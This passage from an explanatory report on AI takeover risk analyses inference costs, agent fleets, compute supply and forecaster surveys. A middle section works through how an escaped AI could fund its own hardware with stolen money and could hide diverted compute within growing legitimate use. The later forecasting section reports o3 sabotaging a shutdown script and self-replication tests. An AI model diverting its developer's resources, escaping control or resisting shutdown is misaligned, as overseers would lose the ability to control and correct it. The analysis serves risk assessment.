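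Rising memory prices also favour companies that bought their chips earlier. Matsuoka (2026) models inference costs and finds that new entrants pay 3.2 times as much as established firms in 2026, 1.9 times as much in 2027 and 3 to 4 times as much by the end of the decade. The gap never closes in his model because established firms keep paying off older machines before new hardware gets cheap. If he is right, few companies will be able to run a superintelligence on a large scale.

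Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But in June, Epoch's newsletter described an estimate that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. When demand grows faster than supply, some users have to pay more or go without.

### Why AI gets cheaper and dearer at once

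In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used old price lists to calculate what it cost to run models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year.

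The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because a better score may take far more inference. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference. The old score then costs a tenth of what it did, and the new record costs ten times what the old one originally cost.

Higher spending on running AI models accounts for more of their progress on some tests than on others. On difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Spending made much less difference on programming and competition mathematics. They also had too little programming data to be sure that the price of a given score had fallen at all.

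Louis Zhu, an economist at Oxford, estimates a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) puts the fall in the price per *token* (a chunk of text, often part of a word) at about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, for models of equal quality. This fall came almost entirely from new models that were better and cost about the same, rather than from price cuts on models already on sale. Half of it came in two months, and Zhu's index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Growing demand for scarce chips might be part of the reason.

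At the other extreme, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models that companies sell. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model will see prices fall faster than the market as a whole. They also measure cost per task rather than per token, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. Zhu tried to measure cost per task too and could not establish that it had fallen, but his data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, so he can't test their result.

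The choice between these estimates matters a great deal for tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Epoch AI has reported that AI solved five Erdős problems, previously unanswered questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of over $220,000, or an average of over $44,000 each. An AI can't predict which attempts will succeed, so a buyer has to pay for failures as well.

| Fall in price each year | What the estimate covers | A $44,000 solution after three years |
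|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Tokens, across the whole market | About $9,500 |
| Five- to tenfold | A given test score | $44 to $350 |
| Thirteenfold | A task, by the cheapest route | About $20 |

Nobody knows whether any of these trends applies to research mathematics, and the problems still unsolved in three years will probably be harder. But even at the slowest estimated rate, the price of an identical solution would fall by more than three-quarters in that time.

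Toby Ord gives less weight to falling prices, because a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If a final run costs $500 million and customers use the model a billion times, training adds only 50 cents to each use, and at ten billion uses it adds 5 cents. If each use also takes $5 of inference, the $5 stays however many customers there are. Progress that relies on more inference therefore creates a lasting expense. Epoch AI replies that the expense may not last long, since the cost of a given capability falls so quickly. Both are right, because a new ability is expensive to use when it first appears but may be cheap a year later.

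Agents can also cost more to run because they are doing bigger jobs, without becoming less efficient. Redwood Research tested this by estimating the longest task that models could complete at least half the time on budgets ranging from a quarter to one thirty-second of the cost of human labour. On the tightest budget, the AI's work could cost at most $10 for a task that would cost $320 if a person did it. Even with these limits, the task length doubled about every three months. Higher spending can't explain most of that improvement, and sceptics can't assume that highly capable agents will stay too expensive to use.

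### A million agents

Suppose each agent costs $10 an hour. A million of them running all year would then cost

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $88 billion

The $10 is a reasonable assumption for today's best models. In the hacking test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour.

A million agents running around the clock would work as many hours as nearly five million full-time employees, at about $18,000 for each employee's worth of hours. But an agent's hour isn't as valuable as an employee's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which Epoch gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, some of its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

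At $88 billion, these agents would cost more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Part of the $88 billion is profit, which a developer using its own model wouldn't pay. At the 40 per cent gross margin that press reports gave for Anthropic in 2025, the developer's cost would be about $53 billion. That is still more than either company could easily spare, but a single tenfold fall in price would bring it to about $5 billion.

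Hardware will not be the obstacle for long. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, so a million would need 0.6 to 3 per cent of it. At $10 an hour each, running even 33 million agents around the clock would cost $2.9 trillion a year. Hardly anyone would pay that for work of today's quality, so either the price will fall a long way or most of that memory will be used for something else.

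A superintelligence could be far more expensive to run than today's agents. If each copy cost $1,000 an hour, $88 billion would pay for only 10,000 copies for a year. By contrast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects the leading developer to run a million superintelligent copies on about 6 per cent of its compute, with much more set aside for the experiments those copies would run. Nobody can check either figure before such a system exists, but the number of copies matters for takeover because much of an AI's advantage over people might come from having so many.

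### How long budgets can keep growing

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to pay for much of this. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total slightly overstates their revenue because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, includes the share that cloud companies keep from sales made through them. This revenue drives the loop mentioned earlier, in which money earned from better AI pays for more compute.

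Developers can raise money before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt was financing Anthropic's new data centres, and that lenders had provided much of it before the company's income rose sharply. Investors who expect a superintelligence to be worth trillions will pay for an attempt long before it earns anything. But they could lose confidence, which would slow the whole industry at once.

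Spending cannot keep growing at this pace indefinitely, though. If OpenAI's $50 billion tripled every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, more than 3 per cent of everything the world produces. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the trends to continue until then, but thinks the largest models will need hundreds of billions of dollars, far less than $4 trillion.

The supply of chips sets a similar limit. Leading developers have been increasing their spending faster than the world has been adding computing power. They can do this by taking a larger share of the total, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute still goes to other users. Suppose the leading developers now use a third of AI compute and the total grows 2.5-fold a year. If their use tripled every year, they would need all of it in about six years, and if it quadrupled, in a little over two. After that, their compute could grow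 only as fast as the industry builds chips and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues also list power and capital among the possible limits on compute.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a superintelligence that takes a few hundred billion dollars to build. If building one with today's methods would take tens of trillions, developers couldn't afford it and would have to wait for cheaper chips or better algorithms. Cost would therefore prevent superintelligence only if the price is in that higher range and stays there.

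### Who could build one, and who would notice

For now, only a handful of companies and perhaps two governments can afford to compete on this scale, and the scale of their spending makes their efforts hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona to help estimate the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

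Trade figures suggest that nobody can completely hide purchases of billions of dollars' worth of computer hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of computer servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI says this mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, the mismatch appeared only after the servers had arrived.

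Inspectors can also see a data centre without knowing what happens inside it. A model's final training run is the easiest activity to look for because it occupies a huge number of chips for months, but it accounts for a small part of research spending and is an unreliable sign of progress. OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much training compute for each new numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which, as Epoch AI points out, took less than GPT-4.5. Inspectors who waited for a training run of record size would have missed GPT-5.

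High costs also don't exclude smaller developers for long. In October 2026, the best *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download) for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads such a model pays only to run it, not to train it. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, its first developer would be the only one to have it for months rather than years.

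Superintelligence may not follow the pattern. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms, which include some of the main publishers of open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. They might not be able to afford a model that cost hundreds of billions of dollars to train, and a developer that could afford it might not give it away. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a six-month lag could be decisive if the first system went from human ability to superintelligence within weeks.

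### What an AI would have to pay for without its owner

An AI that escaped from its developer would not need to pay for its own training. The developer would already have paid the billions, and copying the model means copying a very large file. The copy would then need chips to run on. Epoch AI assumes cabinets of 72 linked chips when it estimates how many users the world's hardware can serve. Renting 72 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.3 million. The latest chips cost more than $2 an hour, but one cabinet can run many copies at once.

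A successful thief could easily afford this. The $1.5 billion that hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in 2025 would pay for about 17,000 agents for a year at $10 an hour each. Running a million agents would take almost sixty thefts of that size a year. A customer renting that much hardware under a false name would also attract attention, especially while chips are scarce. Cost would therefore do little to stop an AI from surviving outside its owner's control, but it would make running a very large number of agents much harder.

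An escaped AI would find it even harder to improve itself. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research in 2024, and the leading developers now spend far more. The AI might avoid some of the experiments by stealing their results or by choosing better which ones to run. It would still have to train its successor somewhere, and a cluster like the one used to train GPT-4.5 is visible from space.

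It would be much cheaper for an AI to stay where it is and use its developer's chips for its own purposes. Rapid growth in legitimate use could help it hide this. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an AI that diverted 1 per cent of this month's use would have as much as all the researchers together used less than seven months ago. Developers can meter every chip and ask what each job was for, but they have to do so while the normal level of use keeps changing.

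Expense is a serious obstacle to an AI acting alone, but hardly any obstacle to one whose developer believes it is doing its job. The company would pay for the chips, the power and the experiments, and would ask the AI to help design the next model, so the AI wouldn't have to divert resources.

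## What forecasters expect and where they disagree

Nobody can calculate the chance of a takeover directly from the evidence on returns, autonomy and cost, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. MacAskill's range is 1 to 40 per cent. Other estimates of the danger from AI vary even more widely, from one in a billion to 70 per cent, partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

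### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what sceptics and people worried about AI actually disagree about. In April and May 2023 they brought together, for the Forecasting Research Institute, eleven sceptics and eleven people the study calls "concerned". In an earlier tournament, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

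Choosing people this way makes for a good debate, but their views are a poor guide to wider opinion. In the earlier tournament, which had a wider range of participants, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
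| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 88% | 90% |
| People develop such AI by 2100 but don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because AI was getting more attention from politicians and the public.

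Both groups thought that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that. The sceptics expected change to be slow, and thought that killing everyone would be hard, that few of the goals an AI might have would require it, and that people would respond to warning signs. When the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median forecast was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics.

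None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of takeover. The study counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed for at least a million years, so an AI ruling over eight billion living people wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe because they had come to think takeover was more likely relative to catastrophe, so the lower estimate isn't reassuring. The question about AI displacing people comes closer to measuring takeover, but it also covers a future in which people willingly hand over power, which some participants didn't consider bad.

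### Events that would change their minds

The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They ranked each event by how far it would move an estimate, weighted by how likely the event was. No event could score highly with the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that an event will raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already adds up to 0.1 per cent.

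The event that would most reduce the disagreement was a finding by METR, or a similar project, that the most capable AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", acquire resources effectively and "successfully evade being deactivated" outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance by the end of 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent. The concerned group gave it a 25 per cent chance. Some of them would be less worried if it happened, because testers would have caught the problem in time.

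Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that even knowing whether this event would happen would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if there were no such finding by 2030.

The next table compares some of the proposed events with what has happened as of late 2026. In each pair of figures, the concerned group's median comes first.

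| Event by 2030 | Chance they gave it | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies the key parts of a solution to one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Probably yes |
| A developer tries to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Arguably yes |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Only in part |
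| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI software and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | No known case |
| An AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | No known case |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the listed mathematical problems, led Alexandr Wang to announce that superintelligence was arriving. But both groups had said in advance that an AI solving one of these problems would hardly change their estimates. The concerned group's median was slightly lower if AI solved one than if it didn't.

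Whether a developer has disabled a power-seeking AI depends on how strictly one reads the question. The study's definition of power-seeking includes hacking and getting round a developer's limits. OpenAI moved to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though those agents had instructions to hack something. It also stopped a training run in September but later resumed training.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself, using 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could usually manage tasks in 15 of the groups, such as renting cloud computers. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping its copies running. The institute did not consider the model a credible threat, but today's models are far more capable. Also in 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research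 found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

These results and the 2026 incidents bring the finding closer, but a model that disables a script in a test hasn't evaded its owner in the real world, and OpenAI could still switch its agents off. The question also doesn't specify how difficult the evasion must be, and copying a small model to a rented server is much easier than breaking into a guarded data centre that can run a leading model.

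Each group would learn the most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI rose to 5 per cent. The concerned group would become less worried if three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, remain very worried, so the other three would all have to become much less worried.

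### Human-level AI, extinction and loss of control

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a larger panel of experts and superforecasters, which it asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

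The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. People often quote those dates without the condition, but someone who holds the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers pointed out a similar confusion. Even if everyone expects 30 per cent of a panel to say that something has happened, the chance of it happening may not be 30 per cent.

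An AI could meet this definition of AGI without being a superintelligence, and its arrival wouldn't be a takeover. Most of the panel, including 57.5 per cent of the experts and 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters, expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, asked a much larger group of 2,778 AI researchers about both human-level AI and disaster for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. As Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, "every task" includes physical work, so this is a very demanding standard. AI Impacts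 also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. That sounds like much the same thing, yet the combined forecast was 2116.

The survey's main question about disaster was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. A takeover could count as severe disempowerment, so this question is more relevant to takeover than one about extinction alone. But it combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 5 per cent belongs to each.

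Another group of respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning loss of control probably made that danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year time limit made no difference to the typical answer, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Depending on the wording, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the risk above 10 per cent.

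AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, before the agents and incidents of 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

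### How much the numbers can show

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly. In one project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades, and many of their participants called their own estimates very rough.

Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either. The sceptics give that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent, and the concerned group gives it 80 per cent. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should end up only about 56 per cent confident in the sceptics' figure (0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.8)).

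The estimates can also change a lot when people think for longer. The organisers asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate was 37 per cent when they had about ten minutes and 17 per cent when they had about an hour.

Many similar answers also don't amount to many independent pieces of evidence. Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and thinks their answers probably echo, among other things, published polls. People who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues may also repeat one another. AI researchers know a lot about building AI, but this doesn't make them experts on how governments would respond to it.

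Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts in the tournament had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results AI achieved by June 2025 on three standard tests of ability, and that superforecasters underestimated progress even more. Any one of these errors could be bad luck, but they were all underestimates.

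The 2026 panel may be repeating the mistake. Its experts' median forecast was for METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months.

People who expect very fast progress have also revised their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

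Faster progress makes it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence soon, but it doesn't by itself show that forecasts of takeover are right. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They doubted that it would want to destroy humanity, that it could, and that people would let it, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence on any of those points.

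Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon. The median sceptic gave the broader set of bad outcomes a 7.6 per cent chance before 2100 and another 12 per cent in the following century. If faster progress moved all of that later risk into this century, the total would be about 20 per cent. The chance of a takeover would be lower, because that set includes disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

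Forecasters can also underestimate how strongly people will respond. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of the attention to AI had not expected so much of it. Rosenberg and colleagues expect most of their questions to resolve by 2030, and the results will show which group better predicted AI over several years. They leave open how much a better record should count in favour of that group's forecast for 2100.
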